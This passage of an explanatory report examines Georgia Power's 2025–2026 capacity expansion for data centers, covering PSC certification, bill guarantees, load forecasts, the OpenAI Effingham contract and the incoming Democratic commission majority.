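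Also in July, the PSC froze Georgia Power's base rates through 2028. Base rates cover plants, lines and other running costs. The freeze excludes storm costs and fuel, which customers pay for separately, so bills can still rise. Georgia Power says growth from large customers made the freeze possible.

The Southern Environmental Law Center had expected a 2025 rate case to examine data center rates in full, but the freeze delayed the next rate case until 2028. In *PSC unanimously votes to approve Georgia Power's data center plan* (2025), the center complained that Georgia Power had avoided an accounting of the downward pressure it promised in the 2023 update case.

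### The 9,885 megawatts

On July 30, 2025, Georgia Power asked the PSC to certify 9,885 megawatts of supply. The 8,500-megawatt limit applied only to the bidding round, which produced 7,999 megawatts. The company found the other 1,886 megawatts outside the round, under exceptions to the PSC's bidding rules. The request was in addition to about 4,080 megawatts that the PSC had approved since the 2023 update.

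The bidding drew 54 proposals totaling 14,902 megawatts, of which 10,160 megawatts passed the initial screening. Georgia Power selected nearly four-fifths of the remaining capacity and would own about 85 percent of what it selected. An independent evaluator and PSC staff oversaw the process.

The table groups the projects listed in the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order Adopting Stipulation and Granting Certification of Capacity*. Rounding makes the total one megawatt higher than the official figure.

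| Supply | Megawatts | Planned start |
|---|---|---|
| Two new gas units at Plant Bowen | 1,482 | November 2029 |
| Two new gas units at Plant Wansley | 1,453 | November 2029 |
| One new gas unit at Plant McIntosh | 757 | November 2030 |
| Georgia Power batteries: Yates 570, Bowen 500, Thomson 500, Wansley 500, Wadley 260, McIntosh 250, South Hall 250, Hammond 193 | 3,023 | November 2027 to November 2030 |
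| Solar with batteries: Laurens County 200, Plant Mitchell 150 | 350 | November 2028 |
| Purchases from gas plants: Tenaska Heard 930, Harris 658, Mid-Georgia 317, Sandersville 146, Dahlberg 74 | 2,125 | June 2028 to December 2030 |
| Purchases from NextEra batteries: Decatur 200, Washington County 150, Dougherty County 120, White Pine 100, White Oak 76 | 646 | December 2027 |
| One more year of a purchase from Mississippi Power | 50 | January 2029 |
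| Total | 9,886 | |

Gas accounts for about 59 percent of the total and batteries for 37 percent. The new gas units are combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust heat of a gas turbine to make more electricity. They suit round-the-clock demand better than the simple-cycle turbines at Yates. Batteries only store power from other plants, and some of these can run for just four hours at full output. The purchases carry much less construction risk because most come from existing plants.

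On November 12, PSC staff advised the commissioners to approve only about a third of the request for now. They called the rest "speculative", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Power, PSC staff strike deal to allow historic data center expansion* (2025). A third is about 3,300 megawatts, close to the total in the contracts Georgia Power had filed under the new rules. Staff also suggested "conditional certification", under which a plant would be approved only once customers had signed for its power. They preferred buying power to building new plants, which customers might have to pay for over decades even if the data centers never came.

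Voters had just replaced two Republican commissioners with Democrats, who would take office in January. The Sierra Club and Southern Alliance for Clean Energy asked the PSC to wait for them, but Chairman Jason Shaw refused. On December 10, the day the final hearing began, staff and Georgia Power signed a stipulation for all 9,885 megawatts. The commissioners adopted it 5–0 on December 19.

Staff got a promise about revenue instead of the condition about signed contracts, along with closer monitoring of construction and a study of whether data centers could cut their use when power is short. The stipulation does not repeat the ban on charging customers for overruns that the PSC had imposed at Yates. The PSC can examine each project for costs to disallow, but Georgia Power may ask for a higher approved cost starting six months before a plant is due to begin operating.

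### The $8.50 guarantee

Georgia Power must design its 2028 rate case so that, from 2029 through 2031, revenue from large customers puts at least $8.50 of downward pressure on the monthly bill of a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. In *Georgia PSC approves plan to deliver savings for electric customers* (2025), Georgia Power valued the benefit at $556 million or more a year across all its customers.

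The guarantee takes effect when the PSC sets rates. The commission estimates the company's costs, subtracts what it expects large customers to pay and sets other customers' rates to cover the rest. If costs are $10 billion a year and Georgia Power must count at least $2 billion from large customers, everyone else pays $8 billion. If the large customers bring in only $1.5 billion, Georgia Power cannot collect the missing $500 million from other customers, and its shareholders take the loss. But if costs rise to $11 billion and revenue from large customers does not rise, everyone else pays $9 billion, and Georgia Power has still met the guarantee.

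Bills should be $8.50 lower than they would otherwise have been, which is not necessarily a cut from current bills. The public cannot check this comparison because the minimum revenue figures are blank in the public version of the *Stipulation*. Its text also does not make clear whether the benefit is net of the cost of serving the new customers. Environmental groups asked the PSC to delay the vote until Georgia Power produced the calculation. "It's about showing their work," said Jennifer Whitfield, a lawyer for the Southern Environmental Law Center. Brandon Marzo, representing Georgia Power, replied that the information was already in the record, and the PSC denied the motion (Rocha, 2025, *Georgia regulators approve massive power grid expansion to serve data centers*).

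The minimum includes revenue from prospective customers as well as those with contracts. This strengthens the guarantee, because Georgia Power has to count revenue from data centers that may never sign.

The Georgia Public Service Commission wrote in *Georgia PSC Commissioners Approve Agreement for New Power Infrastructure* (2025) that the agreement protects customers from higher rates even if the data centers do not come. Shaw said that data centers or, if necessary, Georgia Power itself would pay for the new infrastructure. The stipulation contains only the three-year guarantee, not a general promise like these.

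The commission also said it would have "ample time" to alter or reverse the certification if Georgia Power did not sign enough customers. The company expected to have contracts for all the new supply by the end of 2026, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission (2026). That would be almost three years before the first new gas units are due, but gas plants take years to build, and the company will already have spent money on them. The stipulation has no terms on who would pay for a half-built plant.

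The revenue guarantee ends after 2031. The gas units could run until 2075, according to Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's *Environmental Groups Demand Georgia PSC Reconsider Data Center Energy Plan Overreach* (2026). Minimum bills would last as long as each contract, but a 15-year contract starting in 2030 would end in 2045, when the plants would have 30 years left. Data centers may well renew, and the PSC could impose new protections in later rate cases. If neither happens, other customers could have to cover the remaining costs.

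### $16 billion and $60 billion

Supporters of the expansion often quote its expected construction cost of about $16.5 billion, while critics quote the $50 billion to $60 billion that customers could pay over several decades. Both estimates appear in *Georgia Public Service Commission Approves Georgia Power's Major Generation Expansion*, a summary of the case by the law firm Perkins Coie. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution attributed the larger estimate to PSC staff.

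The two figures differ because customers pay for more than construction. A utility recovers the cost of a plant over its life, along with interest, taxes and a profit for shareholders. The purchases also add to what customers pay but not to the construction cost. Neither figure is the cost to households, since data centers will pay part of the total. Georgia Power still argues that data centers will pay more than they cost to serve.

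Estimates of the risk to households are less settled. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy said PSC staff estimated that bills could rise by about $20 a month. Perkins Coie attributed the same figure to Georgia PIRG, a consumer group, which gave it as the possible result of overbuilding without any protection, so it is best read as a bad case rather than a forecast.

### Attempts to reopen the decision

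Environmental groups petitioned the PSC to reconsider on January 9, 2026. According to Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's *Advocates say Georgia Power overbuilt capacity*, Whitfield pointed to a chart in Georgia Power's testimony that put the approved supply 757 megawatts above projected need in winter 2031, exactly the size of the new gas unit at Plant McIntosh. Georgia Power has to prove need, so this objection could matter even if the company's forecast is right.

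In February, the PSC voted three to two against reopening the case. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia PSC declines to rethink Georgia Power expansion for data centers* reported that the new Democratic commissioners, Peter Hubbard and Alicia Johnson, voted to reopen it and the three Republicans voted against. Hubbard had also filed a motion about the gas units, which he called the most expensive part of the plan.

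On March 25 the groups asked Fulton County Superior Court to reverse the PSC's order, require the commission to weigh the evidence again, and cancel approval of at least the 757 megawatts. Georgia Power said it saw no need to reconsider a "positive, constructive plan". The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. The commission may revisit the matter first. After the November elections gave Democrats a majority, the incoming regulators began targeting the gas plants, according to Canary Media's *New Dem regulators plan to take on Georgia Power's data center gas*.

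## 2026: rising load, the OpenAI contract and a new commission majority

Whether other customers end up paying for the supply the PSC approved in December 2025 depends on how many data centers sign contracts and how much power they then use. Georgia Power reports on the contracts every quarter but publishes far less about the data centers' power use.

### The pipeline and the commitments

The table counts each project at the full load its customer has announced, in megawatts. Most of the figures come from Georgia Power's *Q1 2026 Large Load Economic Development Report* (2026). The September 2025 figures come from Utility Dive (2025), and the June totals are calculated from the quarterly changes it reported. The Southern Environmental Law Center cited the late-2024 figure, which covers only commitments.

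| Date | Large-load pipeline | Committed load | Load that has broken ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 16,000 | 3,600 | 2,900 |
| Late 2024 | – | 8,046 | – |
| June 2025 | about 56,900 | about 8,800 | 3,721 |
| September 2025 | 50,900 | 11,000 | 7,313 |
| December 2025 | 65,900 | 11,800 | 8,000 |
| March 2026 | 73,100 | 12,400 | 8,500 |

In the third quarter of 2025, the pipeline shrank by about 6,000 megawatts while commitments grew by 2,200 megawatts. Projects stay in the pipeline after they sign, so new commitments did not reduce the total. It fell because projects totaling 14,300 megawatts left, more than new projects and expansions added. Georgia Power had also begun to require financial commitments and proof that a site's infrastructure was ready before a project could stay in the pipeline.

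Some of the projects that left the pipeline may never have been real demand, since a developer can approach several utilities about the same data center. The pipeline can therefore become more accurate as it shrinks, and its growth is weak evidence of higher demand. Within six months it had grown by 22,000 megawatts, and one new request in March 2026 was for 3,500 megawatts.

Commitments are better evidence, and they are firmer than in 2023. Of the 31 customers committed by March 2026, 22 had signed contracts, for 9,572 megawatts, and the other nine had only requested service. Data centers accounted for 95 percent of the committed load. Ten of the 31 customers were already online. The "broken ground" measure can overstate near-term demand, because Georgia Power counts a campus at its full announced size even if most of it will not need power for years.

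### A likely entry for QTS

Georgia Power redacts the name and location of every project in the report's attachment but shows the size, the schedule and whether the site is inside Georgia Power's territory. The largest committed project is a 1,429-megawatt data center that is outside the territory and under contract. Its customer planned to draw 768 megawatts in 2026, 1,146 in 2027 and the full amount from 2029.

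This is probably the Fayetteville campus. The size is close to the 1.4 gigawatts that Bloomberg reported, and the 2026 figure falls within the peak load of about 760 to 890 megawatts implied by Epoch AI's estimate. A site outside the territory would also fit the county official's account that QTS chose a different utility from the one the county expected. The other four committed projects of 800 megawatts or more had not yet started. The service date fits less well, because the attachment lists the second quarter of 2024, a year before the city cleared the first building for occupancy, though the early service could have been power for construction.

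If the match is right, Fayetteville made up 12 percent of committed load in March 2026 and 17 percent of the load from projects that had broken ground. It also accounted for about 40 percent of the power all committed customers planned to draw in 2026, so it matters far more to the near-term forecast than to the long-term one. These shares exclude the Atlanta and Suwanee campuses.

### How much power data centers use

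Southern Company had more than 1.2 gigawatts of data center load on its system in the summer of 2026, according to Utility Dive (2026). Data centers used 55 percent more electricity in the second quarter than a year earlier, and 49 percent more over the first half of the year. In November, Southern's chief executive, Chris Womack, put the growth at 52 percent, according to *Georgia PSC changes loom as Southern posts strong earnings* (Swartz, 2026). None of these figures covers Georgia alone, because Southern also owns Alabama Power and Mississippi Power.

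According to the project schedules in Georgia Power's report, committed data centers planned to draw a total of about 1,600 megawatts in 2026, 4,300 in 2027 and 7,200 in 2028. Southern's 1.2 gigawatts is below the 2026 total, even though it includes other states and older data centers. But the comparison is rough, and the schedules appear to refer to the winter at the end of each year, so customers still had months to catch up.

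At 50 percent growth a year, 1.2 gigawatts would become about 3.3 by the winter of 2028/29, less than half of what the committed data centers have announced for Georgia. Georgia Power discounts such announcements in its forecast, but at the average pace of its September 2025 forecast, its peak would still rise by about 5.1 gigawatts over the three winters to 2028/29. On the current trend, data center load across Southern's whole system would rise by only about 2.3 gigawatts. Growth would therefore have to speed up considerably to meet the forecast. That is possible, because data centers add load in large steps and several of the biggest are due to open in 2027 and 2028.

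PSC staff, who have seen more of the underlying data than the public has, testified in November 2025 that data centers were mostly "underperforming expectations" because of cancellations, delays and lower use than announced. Since the 2023 update, 33 data center projects totaling 11,332 megawatts had dropped out of the pipeline, and staff could not tell whether Georgia Power's model allowed for that many withdrawals. In the first quarter of 2026, seven projects in the pipeline delayed their start dates by a year or more, though eleven moved theirs earlier.

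None of this shows whether the forecast for 2028 to 2031 is right, since most of that load has yet to be built. Southern's record electricity sales in the third quarter of 2026 do not show it either, because they came during one of the warmest summers its territory has had in 50 years. A better test would compare each campus's metered load with what its customer announced for that year, but Georgia Power does not publish the metered load.

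### The OpenAI contract

In April 2026, another 3,200 megawatts of commitments brought the total to about 15,600. The addition was almost certainly OpenAI's planned $20 billion campus in Effingham County, near Savannah. *Executed Large Load Contract Filing* (Haswell, 2026) gives the contract's size as 3,210 megawatts, and the March list included an unsigned project of exactly that size. The OpenAI campus would be the state's largest electricity user, needing more than twice the full requirement of QTS's Fayetteville campus.

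The contract runs for 25 years, and Georgia Power will deliver the power in phases from 2028 to 2032. According to Georgia Power (2026), OpenAI agreed to pay for the infrastructure it needs and to let the utility cut its supply by up to 1,000 megawatts when demand is high. These cuts could spare the utility from building plants that would run for only a few hours a year.

Georgia Power filed the contract on July 15, which gave PSC staff until August 14 to object. On August 13 Tom Bond, the commission's director of utilities, said staff would object "unless the company agrees to certain changes", according to The Current GA's *The Tide* (2026). *Georgia Power deal to serve $20B OpenAI data center* (Kann, 2026) noted that this would have been the first objection under the 2025 rules. Georgia Power then moved the deadline to August 26. About an hour before it expired, the company and staff filed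 a joint letter, and staff let the contract through without a vote by the commissioners.

### What PSC staff won

In the letter (Georgia Public Service Commission, 2026), Georgia Power promised not to charge customers below 100 megawatts for a shortfall if a data center ends its contract early. The promise covers households and nearly all businesses. It applies to all data centers whose contracts have gone through staff review, with their costs and revenue considered together.

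In a hypothetical example, Georgia Power forecasts $30 billion in costs to serve these data centers over their initial contracts. One company leaves, and total revenue falls to $27 billion. It pays $2 billion in termination fees, and Georgia Power makes $500 million by selling the spare capacity. That leaves a $500 million shortfall, which Georgia Power cannot seek from smaller customers. The commissioners decide whether other large customers pay it or Georgia Power absorbs the loss.

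The promise has gaps. It is based on forecast costs, so if serving the data centers costs $33 billion instead of the forecast $30 billion, the extra $3 billion does not count as part of the shortfall. It also ends when the departed customer's contract would have ended. And Georgia Power can offset the loss with surplus revenue from other data centers that might otherwise have lowered household bills.

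Georgia Power also raised its guarantee for 2029 through 2031 from $8.50 to $15 a month for a typical household. The company put the benefit at about $950 million a year, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia Power approves OpenAI contract in Effingham County*. The increase applies only to the extent that approved contracts cover the supply certified in December 2025.

According to Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's *Will the New OpenAI Data Center Raise Georgia Power Bills?* (2026), Georgia Power has never produced verifiable evidence that it met a similar promise of $2.89 a month, which it agreed to in 2024, and at one point told regulators that it did not have the calculation.

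### Objections to the deal

Peter Hubbard, one of the two Democratic commissioners, objected that OpenAI could leave before the 25 years were up. He had earlier said that loopholes in the 2025 rules let a company make only four years of payments on a 15-year contract, according to WABE's *State regulator reviews OpenAI-Georgia Power contract* (2026). The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy says a customer that leaves owes only two years of minimum bills. Both accounts conflict with the PSC's April 2025 order, under which the customer owes the minimum for every remaining month. A customer with a $10 million monthly minimum that left with five years remaining would owe $240 million if it had to pay for only two years, but $600 million under the order.

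The public cannot check who is right because Georgia Power has fully redacted all seven contracts. But the joint letter gives the critics some support, because a separate promise about shortfalls would be much less necessary if termination payments always covered the full remaining term.

Hubbard also complained that the contract was larger than most of what the PSC approves in a long-term plan but got far less scrutiny. "You need both the guarantee and the enforceability of the guarantee," he said in The Current GA's *PSC deadline arrives for Georgia Power's 3.2 gigawatt OpenAI data center contract* (2026), adding that enforcement would take three votes. Alicia Johnson, the other Democrat, had called for rigorous scrutiny but supported the final agreement. Before the changes, Georgia Power said it was confident in the contract's financial safeguards. Afterward, a spokesman said the new terms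 strengthened an existing pledge that households and small businesses would not bear the financial risk of data centers, according to The Current GA's *PSC boosts safeguards in Georgia Power's massive contract with OpenAI* (2026).

Environmental groups had asked staff to object. In a letter published by NRDC (2026), they called for contracts of at least 20 years, minimum bills based on at least 80 percent of reserved capacity, and collateral in cash or bank letters of credit. OpenAI's 25-year contract meets the first demand, provided the company cannot leave cheaply. Nobody outside the process can tell whether it meets the other two.

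The groups also raised a problem with how the PSC allocates the cost of power plants, which no contract can fix by itself. The PSC divides that cost among customer classes by their share of demand at the monthly peaks, and households were assigned about half in the last rate case. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy calculated that adding OpenAI's 3.2 gigawatts to a 16-gigawatt peak would cut the households' share to about 42 percent. Households would still pay more in total if the cost of power plants rose by more than 20 percent, unless the PSC changed the formula or used revenue from data centers to cover the difference. An increase of that size is plausible because new plants cost about twice as much as older ones, according to the group.

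### What the public will learn

Georgia Power agreed to publish a summary of the OpenAI contract within ten days of the letter, and a summary of each later contract when it files that contract. It will also report twice a year on how its data center customers are performing and operating. Kann and Swartz noted that it was unclear how detailed the summaries would be.

QTS's original contract for Fayetteville probably falls outside both promises. The summaries cover contracts that Georgia Power submits to staff for review, and the letter uses the same review to define the data center customers. QTS appears to have signed before that review began. For OpenAI, the public knows the customer's name, the contract's length and size, and how much load the utility can cut. Georgia Power has confirmed none of these details for QTS. If QTS signs a new contract of 100 megawatts or more for its eastern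 expansion, Georgia Power should release a summary of it.

### The next round of supply

Womack told analysts in the summer that the OpenAI contract "pushes us beyond our recently approved capacity by right around 1 GW". In November 2025, PSC staff had counted only about 1,900 megawatts of contracts under the new rules. The 1 GW shortfall is about as large as the load OpenAI has agreed to cut when demand is high, but it is unclear whether Womack had already accounted for that cut.

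His figure also weakens the practical case for canceling the 757 megawatts at Plant McIntosh that environmental groups call surplus. But the court will presumably judge the PSC's decision on the evidence the commissioners had at the time, and a signed contract does not guarantee that a data center will operate.

Georgia Power is already seeking another 2,000 to 6,000 megawatts by the end of 2033 from gas plants, batteries or renewables paired with batteries, according to BriefGlance's *Georgia Power Seeks 2-6 GW Capacity Amidst Rapid Load Growth*, an automated news summary. Southern expected to announce the selected projects by the end of 2026. Its five-year spending plan, now $85 billion, could reach $100 billion if Georgia Power and Alabama Power build the new supply themselves. A utility earns a profit on plants it owns but usually not on power it buys, so shareholders have a stake in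 which bids win.

The method for choosing among the bids has also become controversial. In November, Krugman (2026) reported in *An Obscure Utility Calculation Is Putting a Thumb on the Scale* that a little-known calculation may favor gas. Comparing a gas plant with a battery requires assumptions about fuel prices and how reliable each is at peak demand, and modest changes in these assumptions can change how the bids rank.

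### The new majority

On November 3, 2026, voters reelected Hubbard and elected another Democrat, Shelia Edwards. With Johnson, they will hold three of the PSC's five seats from January 2027, the first Democratic majority in 30 years. The six rate increases under Republican leadership had added about $43 to monthly bills, and the Democrats campaigned on those bills and on closer scrutiny of data center contracts.

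The commissioners have the least power over contracts already signed, because the minimum bills in them are fixed and the rate freeze lasts through 2028. Three commissioners can reject a new contract if staff object, and they could rewrite the review process so that the largest contracts always need a vote. The environmental groups suggested a threshold of 500 megawatts or $1 billion of investment.

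Reversing the December 2025 certifications would be harder. The Georgia Public Service Commission had left that option open in case too few data centers signed contracts. Womack says Georgia Power has now signed more than enough, so the new majority would need another reason, such as the cost of the gas units.

The Democrats will have much more influence over the next decisions. Georgia Power needs certification for the supply it is now choosing, and in July 2028 it must file the rate case that puts the $15 guarantee into effect. The commissioners will then decide how to divide the cost of the new plants among customers and who pays if data centers have left early. Hubbard said during the campaign that shareholders would pay in that case under a Democratic commission.

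Governor-elect Keisha Lance Bottoms, a Democrat, campaigned on a temporary statewide moratorium on data centers, which would probably need the legislature's approval. Several bills to curb the state's tax credits for data centers failed in the 2026 session, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission. A moratorium on new projects might spare campuses already under construction, such as Fayetteville, but could stop QTS's eastern expansion. It could also reopen the August agreement, because Georgia Power and PSC staff agreed to consider changes if a new law seriously undermines its terms.
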